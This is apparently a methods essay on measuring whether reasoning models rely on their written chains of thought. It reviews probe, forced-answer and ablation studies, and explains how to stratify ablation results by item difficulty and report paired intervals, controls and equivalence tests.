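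Forced answering is another name for early answering. It needs no training, and the model can use all its layers to produce the answer.

The second model, called a monitor, was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It read the text so far and named the option the chain had settled on, or replied that the chain had not settled on one. Allowing that reply discourages the monitor from solving the question itself.

When the probe does much better than the monitor, the activations contain an answer that is not yet evident from the text. That finding is more relevant to faithfulness than to reliance. Forced answering, which is an ablation, provides more direct evidence about reliance.

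### Easy and hard benchmarks

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the first step, and its confidence did not change while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

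On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, all the measures started much lower. For R1 they then rose at nearly the same rate. Boppana and colleagues summarise this in a performativity rate. They plot each method's accuracy against the share of the chain written so far and compare the slopes:

performativity rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|, averaged over the chain

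Suppose that over the whole chain, the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% and the monitor's rises steadily from 50% to 95%. The slopes are then 0.10 and 0.45, so the rate is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The last column of this table gives an approximate combined figure that weights every question in the two benchmarks (5,280 and 198 questions) equally.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond | Pooled |
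|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.43 |

R1's performativity rate is near zero on hard questions, where the two models differ greatly. The pooled figures obscure this difference and make the models look about equally performative. Weighting the two benchmarks equally would give 0.21 and 0.33 instead.

The rate compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout. A rate near zero therefore does not mean that the text reveals everything in the activations.

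The benchmarks also differ in content as well as difficulty. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA asks for several steps of reasoning in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU, which could have made it worse at reading answers on GPQA. That is unlikely to explain the contrast, because further training on 20 GPQA questions hardly helped, and replacing the probe with forced answering gave R1 rates similar to the probe's, 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA.

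Within MMLU, the probe's behavior varied between chains. In 215 of 522 R1 chains, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and stayed so. Some other chains changed direction late. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would fit Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

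Early stopping replaces the rest of the reasoning with the probe's answer once the probe's confidence passes a threshold. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 differ somewhat. A 95% threshold saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA, and each kept 97% of the original accuracy. These figures are averages, and the lost accuracy may come mainly from questions on which the model needed to keep writing.

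### The same questions in smaller models

Comparing models on the same questions avoids the differences between benchmarks. Boppana and colleagues tested R1 and four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained on its output on MMLU. The probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. This would be expected if the same questions are harder for smaller models, so they have to work out more of the answer in writing.

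The evidence for a steady trend with model size is weaker, because the three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar curves, and R1 differs from the smaller models in architecture and training as well as size. In the smaller models, the probe improved over the chain while forced answering stayed flat, so the two methods give different estimates of when the answer became available. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the abrupt request for an answer may be too unlike the models' normal output. They left out GPQA because it was so hard for the smaller models that their answer choices became uninformative.

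### Answers that settle early on hard questions

Other evidence suggests that models settle on an answer early even when questions are hard. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found the last point at which the answer changed. They report that 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens on three hard benchmarks came after that point.

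| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens after the last change | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |

The reported range comes from the smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences. Smoothing removes brief flips, but it also removes a real change in the last sentence or two, and so counts the text leading up to that change as unnecessary.

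The share was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the model almost always got wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem may settle on a guess and keep writing, so an early answer on these questions is weak evidence that the model can solve hard problems without the text it writes. The share was smallest on AIME, where the model was usually right.

The overall results also combine very different tasks. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries. After smoothing, the figure was 1% when the model chose a software tool, 33% on multiple-choice questions, 37% when it wrote search queries and 77% on numerical problems. Using a probe to determine when to stop saved about half the tokens, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points on the multiple-choice questions and 19.2 points on the numerical problems. Guessing may account for part of that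 difference.

An answer that settles halfway through a chain may still depend on the first half. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) by dropping every item that the model answered correctly without reasoning. In the remaining chains, they looked for the commitment boundary, the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Its position depended more on the model family than on benchmark difficulty. The models could answer these items long before the end of the chain, but they needed the reasoning they had already written to do so.

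### Unneeded text or checking

Scalena and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning on either side of the boundary, which tests its influence on the answer more directly than decoding does. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains for AIME 2025, they changed a share of the numbers by up to 5 and made the model answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
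|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the earlier text, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only the corrupted text. The model could still use the intact earlier text when they corrupted the later text, yet changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless, since it may have functions that forced answers don't measure.

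Checking is one such function. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks unnecessary in that chain, but checking is useful in other chains where it finds a mistake. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the rechecks in several models' mathematical reasoning, and found that between 85% and 95% merely confirmed the earlier result, on both easier and harder benchmarks. Rechecking could still help substantially. If each recheck had a 5% chance of correcting an error, independently of the others, ten rechecks would correct at least one error in about 40% of solutions.

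The measured benefit of continuing after a first answer is smaller. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first stating a possible answer to a mathematics problem. This text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Kang and colleagues then stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first answer | Tokens saved |
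|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |

The loss on AIME was almost twice as large, although stopping removed a smaller share of the text. This is consistent with checking being more useful on hard problems, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Removing the later text also more than doubled the error rate on the easy benchmark, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

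Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, indirectly reduced how much models checked themselves by putting long passages of Shakespeare before a problem. In Qwen3-32B, this shortened the reasoning before the first possible answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%. In tests of two other models on 30 olympiad problems, most of the accuracy loss came from medium and hard problems. Less checking may explain this, but so may the shorter reasoning before the first answer, or some other effect of the irrelevant text.

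### The next candidate or the final answer

A probe that reads an answer from a model's activations may be detecting what the model is about to write. Just before the model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, even if the model later rejects the candidate.

Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using an artificial task in which models consider several candidates before choosing one. At the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, and before the right one had appeared, they trained separate probes of the same kind to predict the next candidate and the final answer. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with chance in brackets.

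| Model | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could therefore read, almost perfectly, a candidate that the model would later reject. The final answer became readable mainly just before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before it.

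The probe was sensitive enough to pick up a weak signal for the final answer. When the researchers added an artificial signal for the right candidate to Qwen's activations, at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%. The model might still store its answer in a form the probe cannot read. There may also have been no early decision to find, because the task seems to require written reasoning. When Llama had to answer directly, it was right only 17.8% of the time, no better than chance.

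Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking turned on, using a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. At points where the next option the model mentioned was not its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next option. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe was not just solving the questions.

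These experiments differ in model, task, probe and positions in the text, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing two models on both tasks, but some of the probes failed to train on the artificial task. They rightly do not treat that failure as evidence that the information was missing.

Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce early decoding on MMLU-Redux with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final answer 29.4% of the time, against 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. This is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues, because the probe used only the last 64 tokens and Boppana and colleagues also found later decoding in small models. The probe again predicted the next option discussed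 better than the final answer, but a control failed: a probe trained on shuffled labels predicted the next option 42.6% of the time instead of the expected third, apparently because models tend to discuss options in order. Han and colleagues therefore do not count this experiment as support for their main result.

### From decodability to reliance

A probe may predict a model's answer early even if the model can reach that answer only by writing more, so early prediction does not show that the remaining text is unnecessary. Suppose a model reliably adds sixteen numbers by keeping a running total. Anyone with a calculator can predict its final answer before it writes a word, but the model would still fail without the running total.

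Early signals can also be too vague to replace the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that probes can sometimes detect the gist of an answer early in a chain, but these predictions are less accurate than the answers models give without any reasoning. Probes can read precise answers only near the end of the chain.

Even when a model doesn't need its reasoning, the reasoning can still change its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to read a model's answer from its activations just before the reasoning began. They tested five small models on four tasks with two possible answers, and scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. On spotting anachronisms, where reasoning usually helped little,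 it was almost 0.99 or higher in every model.

On the anachronism task, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the models' correct answers, while replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half. The models could answer without the reasoning but often followed it when it was there, so an answer that a probe can read early may still change.

Each kind of test supports a different conclusion about a given point in the chain:

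| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the final answer | The activations contain information that predicts the answer |
| A forced answer matches the final one | The model can give that answer without the remaining text |
| The answer survives misleading later text | The model does not simply follow that text |
| Removing the probe's signal changes the answer | The model uses the information the probe reads |

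Jia and Mu trained probes to distinguish bypass from error propagation, but these probes have the same limit. By themselves, they show only that the outcome is predictable.

Experiments that alter the signal itself have so far been inconclusive. Cox and colleagues could often reverse an answer by adding the probe's direction to the activations, more often than by adding random directions of the same size. But they added it at every later token, including those where the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the choice of words rather than an earlier decision. They had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector before a candidate's name with one from before another name. The model then wrote the other name 70.0% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

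A more complete test would use easy and hard items from the same task and intervene at the point where a probe first predicts the final answer with confidence. The researcher would compare the intact chain with two ablations. One removes the remaining text and forces an answer, and the other removes the probe's signal but lets the model keep writing. Removing a random signal of the same size would serve as a control. If removing the text changes the answer mainly on hard items, the model relies on its later reasoning on those items, even though a probe could already predict the result. If removing the signal changes the answer more than the control does, the model was using the information the probe detected.

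## Running and reporting an ablation by difficulty

The same procedure works whether an ablation removes written reasoning, a layer, an attention head or the signal that a probe reads:

1. State the claim and the inputs it covers.
2. Fix the difficulty measure and the strata before running the ablation.
3. Fill the hard strata deliberately.
4. Keep the type and strength of the intervention the same in every stratum.
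5. Run every item intact, ablated and with a control, and repeat the runs if the answers vary.
6. Score both correctness and a continuous measure such as the margin.
7. Test whether the effect changes with difficulty.
8. Report every stratum.

### Stating the claim

"The model does not rely on layer 20" is too vague to test, because it leaves open which inputs, which kind of removal and which score the researcher has in mind. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a statistical framework for experiments that intervene on a network, writes the quantity to estimate as

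θ = average of *Y*(*x*, *i*), with *x* drawn from *D* and *i* drawn from Π

Here *D* is the population of inputs, Π is the rule for choosing interventions, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. A testable version of the claim would be that deleting layer 20 (Π) lowers accuracy (*Y*) by less than 2 points on word problems like those in GSM8K (*D*).

The choice of Π can change the result substantially. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then tested whether the simplified network still gave the same answer as the original when some of the remaining units took their values from a different image. With a 10% chance of swapping each unit's value, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, it agreed only 68.9% of the time, so both figures are hard to interpret without the swap probability.

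### Choosing strata in advance

Averages can hide similar differences in medical trials. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) describes an imaginary treatment that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes in every group of patients. Three-quarters of the patients have a 4% risk of a bad outcome and the rest have a 20% risk. On average, doctors must treat 50 patients to prevent one bad outcome, but they must treat 100 of the lower-risk patients or 20 of the high-risk patients to do the same. A treatment can also have no average effect and still help a high-risk group substantially.

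Kent and colleagues recommend grouping patients by their predicted risk, preferably using a formula developed on other data. They also recommend specifying any other important subgroups, their cut-offs and the expected direction of the difference before looking at the results. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* divides the patients in a stroke trial into four groups by risk predicted from the trial's own data, but acknowledges that a good outside formula is preferable.

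In an ablation study, a difficulty rating from other models, or the difficulty setting of a program that generates the questions, serves the same purpose as an outside risk model. Either one avoids the false effects that arise when researchers sort and score items on the same trials.

Researchers can still run analyses they think of later, as long as they label them as such. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how small models decide whether to call a software tool, includes an analysis that accounts for item difficulty. The paper states that this analysis was added after the registered one was run and that it carries "no confirmatory weight".

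Hard items are usually rare in existing benchmarks, so the researcher should collect more of them than a random draw would provide. This distorts the overall average, but reweighting can correct it.

### A constant intervention and a matched control

A researcher cannot always keep an intervention constant in every respect. Deleting the last five steps of every chain of thought may remove all the reasoning on an easy question and a tenth of it on a hard one. Deleting the second half of every chain keeps the share constant but removes much more text from the hard questions. The researcher has to choose the rule that fits the claim and report how much text it removed in each difficulty stratum.

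The same intervention can do more damage on hard items because they are fragile, so every difficulty stratum needs a control. For corrupted reasoning, the researcher can let the model continue from an uncorrupted step. For components inside the network, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) describes a control for mean ablation, which replaces a block's output with its average and so adds a vector to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed.

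They tested this on MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. In the smallest model, the most damaging ablation of a single block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled version lowered it by 1.29. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block as the most important, although the network is mainly sensitive to disturbances at that position. The control can also reveal real contributions. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did.

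A single shuffle can give a misleading result. For one block of a third classifier, Swin-T, the ablation seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than the control when Kousar and Zia used one shuffle, but only 0.32 points more when they averaged ten.

Mean ablation also depends on which inputs supply the average. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision larger images, ablation did 0.23 points more damage than the control if they recomputed the averages on those images. If they reused the averages from the smaller images, the difference disappeared. An average taken mostly from easy items could likewise distort the results on hard ones. To check that hard items do not receive a stronger disturbance, a researcher can measure it in each stratum:

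relative disturbance = ‖replacement − original‖ / ‖residual stream‖

### Paired counts and intervals

In the 1,000-item test from earlier, the ablation lowers accuracy from 99% to 98% on the 800 easy items and from 70% to 20% on the 200 hard ones. Suppose that on the hard items the model loses 104 right answers and gains 4, and that on the easy items it loses 10 and gains 2. For a stratum of *n* items,

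effect = (lost − gained) / *n*

standard error = √( ((lost + gained)/*n* − effect²) / *n* )

95% interval = effect ± 1.96 × standard error

On the hard items, the effect is 100/200, or 50 points. The standard error is √((0.54 − 0.25)/200) = 0.038, so the interval is about ±7.5 points. On the easy items, the effect is 8/800, or 1 point, and the interval is about ±0.85.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends the paired variance, which these formulas apply to right-or-wrong scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises researchers to use paired comparisons where practical, because they reduce the error without using more resources. Treating the two runs as independent samples would give intervals of ±8.4 and ±1.2 points, and the drop on the easy items would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

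The formula also gives the number of hard items a study needs. At the same rates of change, 50 hard items would give an interval of about ±15 points, and 446 would give ±5. A random draw from a population with 5% hard items would need almost 9,000 items to include 446 hard ones.

If the main aim is to compare the two strata, the best split of 1,000 items is about 815 hard and 185 easy, because the effect varies much more among the hard items. The interval for the difference between the strata would then be ±4.1 points instead of ±7.5.

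The formula is less reliable when few answers change. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be if losses and gains were equally likely. The model-comparison library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact version of the test when fewer than 25 answers have changed. For the easy items, the exact version gives a *p*-value of 0.039. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider this version too cautious and prefer one that counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives 0.022.

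### Repeated answers and repeated looks

When a model samples its answers at random, part of the uncertainty comes from the answers and part from the choice of questions. Wang calls these prediction noise and data noise. With *k* answers per question in each condition,

variance of the average effect = (data variance + prediction variance / *k*) / *n*

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, and that on MATH-500 the standard error from data noise is typically less than half that from prediction noise. If it were exactly half, sampling eight answers per question instead of one would reduce the total standard error by 45%, and sampling an unlimited number would reduce it by 55%.

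Eight answers to one question are not equivalent to one answer to each of eight questions, so Chandrahas resamples whole questions, with all their answers, when calculating an interval. If the items come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the researcher should resample the groups.

The intervals above also assume that the researcher chose the number of items in advance. Someone who checks the results after every batch and stops when they look convincing will find too many false effects. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks, but the simplest of these would be ±38 points for the 200 hard items, compared with ±19 for an equally conservative method with a fixed sample size.

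A second method adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer prompts. Asiaee used both methods to test whether restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2-small recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The adaptive method confirmed this with 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simple one.

### A model results table

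A full report of the example could look like this, with invented figures for the margins and the control:

| | Easy | Hard | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right with the part intact | 792 (99%) | 140 (70%) | 932 (93.2%) |
| Right after the ablation | 784 (98%) | 40 (20%) | 824 (82.4%) |
| Answers lost | 10 | 104 | 114 |
| Answers gained | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Drop in accuracy, in points | 1.0 ± 0.85 | 50.0 ± 7.5 | 10.8 ± 1.6 |
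| Share of right answers that needed the part | 1.3% | 74.3% | 12.2% |
| Drop in accuracy with the control, in points | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Average fall in margin, in logits | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average fall in margin with the control, in logits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On the hard items, the control accounts for only 3 of the 50 points, so fragility cannot explain most of the loss. On the easy items, accuracy hardly falls, but the margin falls by 2.1 logits, about ten times as much as with the control. The part therefore contributes to easy answers too, and most of these answers stay correct because their margins are large.

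### Testing whether the effect depends on difficulty

The researcher has to test the difference between the hard-item drop and the easy-item drop directly, because one can be significant and the other insignificant even when the two drops do not truly differ. In the example, the difference is 50 − 1 = 49 points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two drops' squared standard errors, which gives an interval of about ±7.5 points.

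*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) applies a similar standard to features that may detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing the features must affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features does, leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The third condition rules out features whose removal affects all sentences equally.

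The size of an effect can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with margins and probabilities. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) reanalysed two experiments on why people more readily believe statements they have heard before. They found that repetition can have its largest effect on ambiguous statements when measured in percentages, but a constant effect on a hidden scale of plausibility.

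Researchers should therefore test the difference on more than one scale. In the example, the log-odds of a right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by 2.23 on the hard items and 0.70 on the easy ones. The difference is 1.53, with an interval of about ±0.73, so the effect still depends on difficulty. But in log-odds it is only about three times as large on the hard items, compared with 50 times in percentage points.

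If removing the reasoning lowers scores on hard items and raises them on easy ones, the two effects remain opposite, and therefore unequal, on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, makes this point about any effect that changes direction between two settings.

### Bins or a fitted curve

Instead of dividing the items into strata, a researcher can fit a model to all of them:

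log-odds of a right answer = item's own level + *b* × ablated + *c* × ablated × difficulty

"Ablated" is 1 for runs without the part and 0 for intact runs. The number *c* measures how the effect changes with difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a related model in which each question has its own random level. With two conditions, this model gives the same result as a paired comparison, and it can also handle three or more, such as intact, ablated and control.

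A fitted model uses all the information in the difficulty ratings and needs no cut-offs, but it can fail badly if the curve has the wrong shape. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy by 1 point on easy items, 50 on hard ones and 2 on items the model nearly always fails. A straight line through these three values rises by only half a point per stratum, which would suggest that difficulty hardly matters, whereas reporting the three strata separately would show the peak.

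A wide stratum can mix items that need the ablated part with items that don't. A sensible compromise is to report three or more strata as the main result and fit a nonlinear curve as a check.

### Reweighting to another mix

A reader may care about a different mix of easy and hard items from the one in the test. The researcher can recalculate the weighted average with new shares *w*. Its standard error combines those of the strata:

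standard error = √(*w*₁²*SE*₁² + *w*₂²*SE*₂² + …)

If 40% of the inputs are hard, the drop in the example is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 50 = 20.6 points, with an interval of about ±3.0. Weighting each item by its stratum's new share divided by its old share gives the same average. Here the weights are 0.75 for easy items and 2 for hard ones.

Asiaee uses such weights when an experimenter focuses on interventions that seem likely to cause failures. If at least 70% of the interventions still come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so a few unusual cases cannot dominate the average. But targeting likely failures did not make the tests faster. Ordinary sampling typically needed 88 trials to show that one simplified digit network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time, while sampling guided by earlier failures needed 118.

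Reweighting assumes that the items in each stratum resemble those in the new population. If the hard questions in the test are mostly arithmetic and the hard requests in practice are mostly legal, the new average may be wrong even if its interval is narrow. Reweighting also doesn't work if a stratum has no items.

### Keeping only the items the model got right

Many studies discard items that the intact model gets wrong. On the hard items, this changes the estimate from 50 points to 74% (104/140). Both figures are correct, but the first is the fall in accuracy across all hard items, and the second is the share of the intact model's correct answers that the ablated model gets wrong.

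The filter counts chance changes as losses, discards the answers the model gained, and makes the test easier. Easy items make up 80% of the original test but 85% of the filtered test, and the remaining hard items are probably easier than the discarded ones.

To correct for chance, the researcher can run the intact model a second time on the selected items. If it misses 21 of the 140 hard items, it loses 15% of its right answers without any ablation. The excess loss from the ablation is 74% − 15% = 59 percentage points. Studies that filter their items should report this figure and the results for all items.

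### Means, medians and the minority

Some researchers report the median effect because a few extreme items can distort a mean, but a median can hide more than a mean when only a minority of items need the ablated computation. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin by 5 logits on 40% of the items and does nothing to the rest. The mean effect is 2 logits, but the median is 0 and would still be 0 if the affected items lost 50 logits each.

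With right-or-wrong scores, the median drop can take only a few values. Across the whole 1,000-item test it is 0, although the mean is 10.8 points. On the hard items it is 1, because the model lost slightly more than half of the answers. If it had lost 96 answers instead of 104, the median would have been 0, but the mean would still have been 46 points instead of 50.

The mean is therefore the better main figure when the question is whether some items need the part, but it cannot show how unevenly the effect is spread across items. For a continuous score, the researcher can also report the 90th percentile or the share of items whose margin falls by more than a preset amount. These figures would show whether a mean drop of 2 logits comes from 40% of the items losing 5 each or from all of them losing 2.

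### When one average is enough

Some decisions depend only on the average drop in accuracy. Suppose a company wants to prune a model that answers a million requests a day, 2% of them hard, and every wrong answer costs the company the same amount. In the example, the reweighted drop is 1.98 points, so pruning would cause about 19,800 more wrong answers a day. Almost half of them would come from the easy requests, because there are so many. Reporting the strata separately would not change the expected cost.

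This works only if the mix of requests is known and stable. If the share of hard requests rises to 10%, the number of extra errors rises to 59,000. The average is also the wrong basis for a decision if mistakes on hard requests do more harm, for example because users cannot easily check the answers.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone may be enough when a benchmark closely matches the task a model will perform, but they warn against relying on it otherwise. In their tests, compressed models that had kept their benchmark accuracy but changed many individual answers did significantly worse in free-form conversations.

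### Exaggerating reliance with strata

Reporting only one stratum can also make a model seem more reliant on intermediate computation than it is. In the example, a researcher could truthfully report that removing the part cuts accuracy by 50 points without mentioning that this applies to only a fifth of the test. Readers might then expect the same loss in ordinary use. Reporting the result for every stratum, along with its share of the items, avoids this problem.

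Choosing strata after seeing the results can make an effect appear where none exists. If a researcher tries 20 independent ways of selecting a "hard" group, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* describes the same problem in medical trials, where repeated subgroup comparisons produce both false positives and false negatives. Guidelines for those trials recommend testing only the few subgroups where there is earlier evidence of a difference or a strong reason to expect one.

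A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. Chandrahas compared published MMLU scores for nine models and corrected for all 36 possible pairs. After this correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

A researcher who searches for the most important component, such as a head, should measure its effect on items not used in the search, as Huang did.

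### Judging a published null result

A study may be too small to detect an ablation's effect, so a statistically insignificant drop is not evidence that there was none. To support a null result, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the drop, usually at 90%, lies within that margin.

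Kousar and Zia set their margin at 0.10 percentage points after a pilot but before the main runs, partly because the damage from different shuffles of the same disturbance varied by about that much. In the smallest MambaVision model, the average difference between the ablations and their controls ranged from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well within the margin. Kousar and Zia point out that an absolute margin is easy to meet when the ablations do little damage.

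Even an equivalence test can miss a large effect on a few hard items. Suppose the 1,000-item test had 980 easy items and 20 hard ones, with the same effects as before. The average drop would be 1.98 points, with a 90% interval of about 1.2 to 2.7. The researcher could declare the two conditions equivalent within 3 points, although accuracy on the hard items had fallen by 50 points. Saturated scores make this worse. In simulations for *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, equivalence tests supported "no difference" near both ends of the scale even though the groups differed.

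Consider this invented abstract:

> We replaced a large model's written reasoning with dots on 2,000 questions from three standard benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.3%, but the drop was not significant (paired test, *p* = 0.08). We conclude that the model's answers depend little on its written reasoning.

These questions help to judge it:

1. Which inputs does the claim cover? The researchers tested three benchmarks but drew a conclusion about the model's reasoning in general.
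2. How many items could have needed the reasoning? The model got 95.3% right without it, so at most 94 of the 2,000 questions did.
3. How many answers did the model lose and gain? The abstract gives only the net loss of 16. A paired *p*-value of 0.08 implies that about 84 answers changed, so the model probably lost about 50 and gained about 34.
4. How large a loss on hard items would fit the result? The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7 points. If 40 of the questions were hard, a 50-point drop on those would lower the average by 1 point, which is well within the interval.
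5. Did the researchers measure anything besides accuracy? They report no margins, so the reasoning may have strengthened many answers that stayed right without it.
6. Can this ablation detect reliance where it exists? The researchers should repeat it on a task that requires written steps, such as long sums. Kousar and Zia ran this kind of check when freezing part of their network had only a modest effect. They froze the same part of a language model that could copy repeated text, and its copying accuracy fell from 19% to at most 2.5%.
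7. Could the model have replaced the missing reasoning? The researchers need to confirm that it answered immediately after the dots.
8. Did the researchers choose the strata and the equivalence margin in advance? They report neither.

The results show only that replacing the written reasoning with dots probably lowers this model's accuracy by less than 2 points on questions like these.
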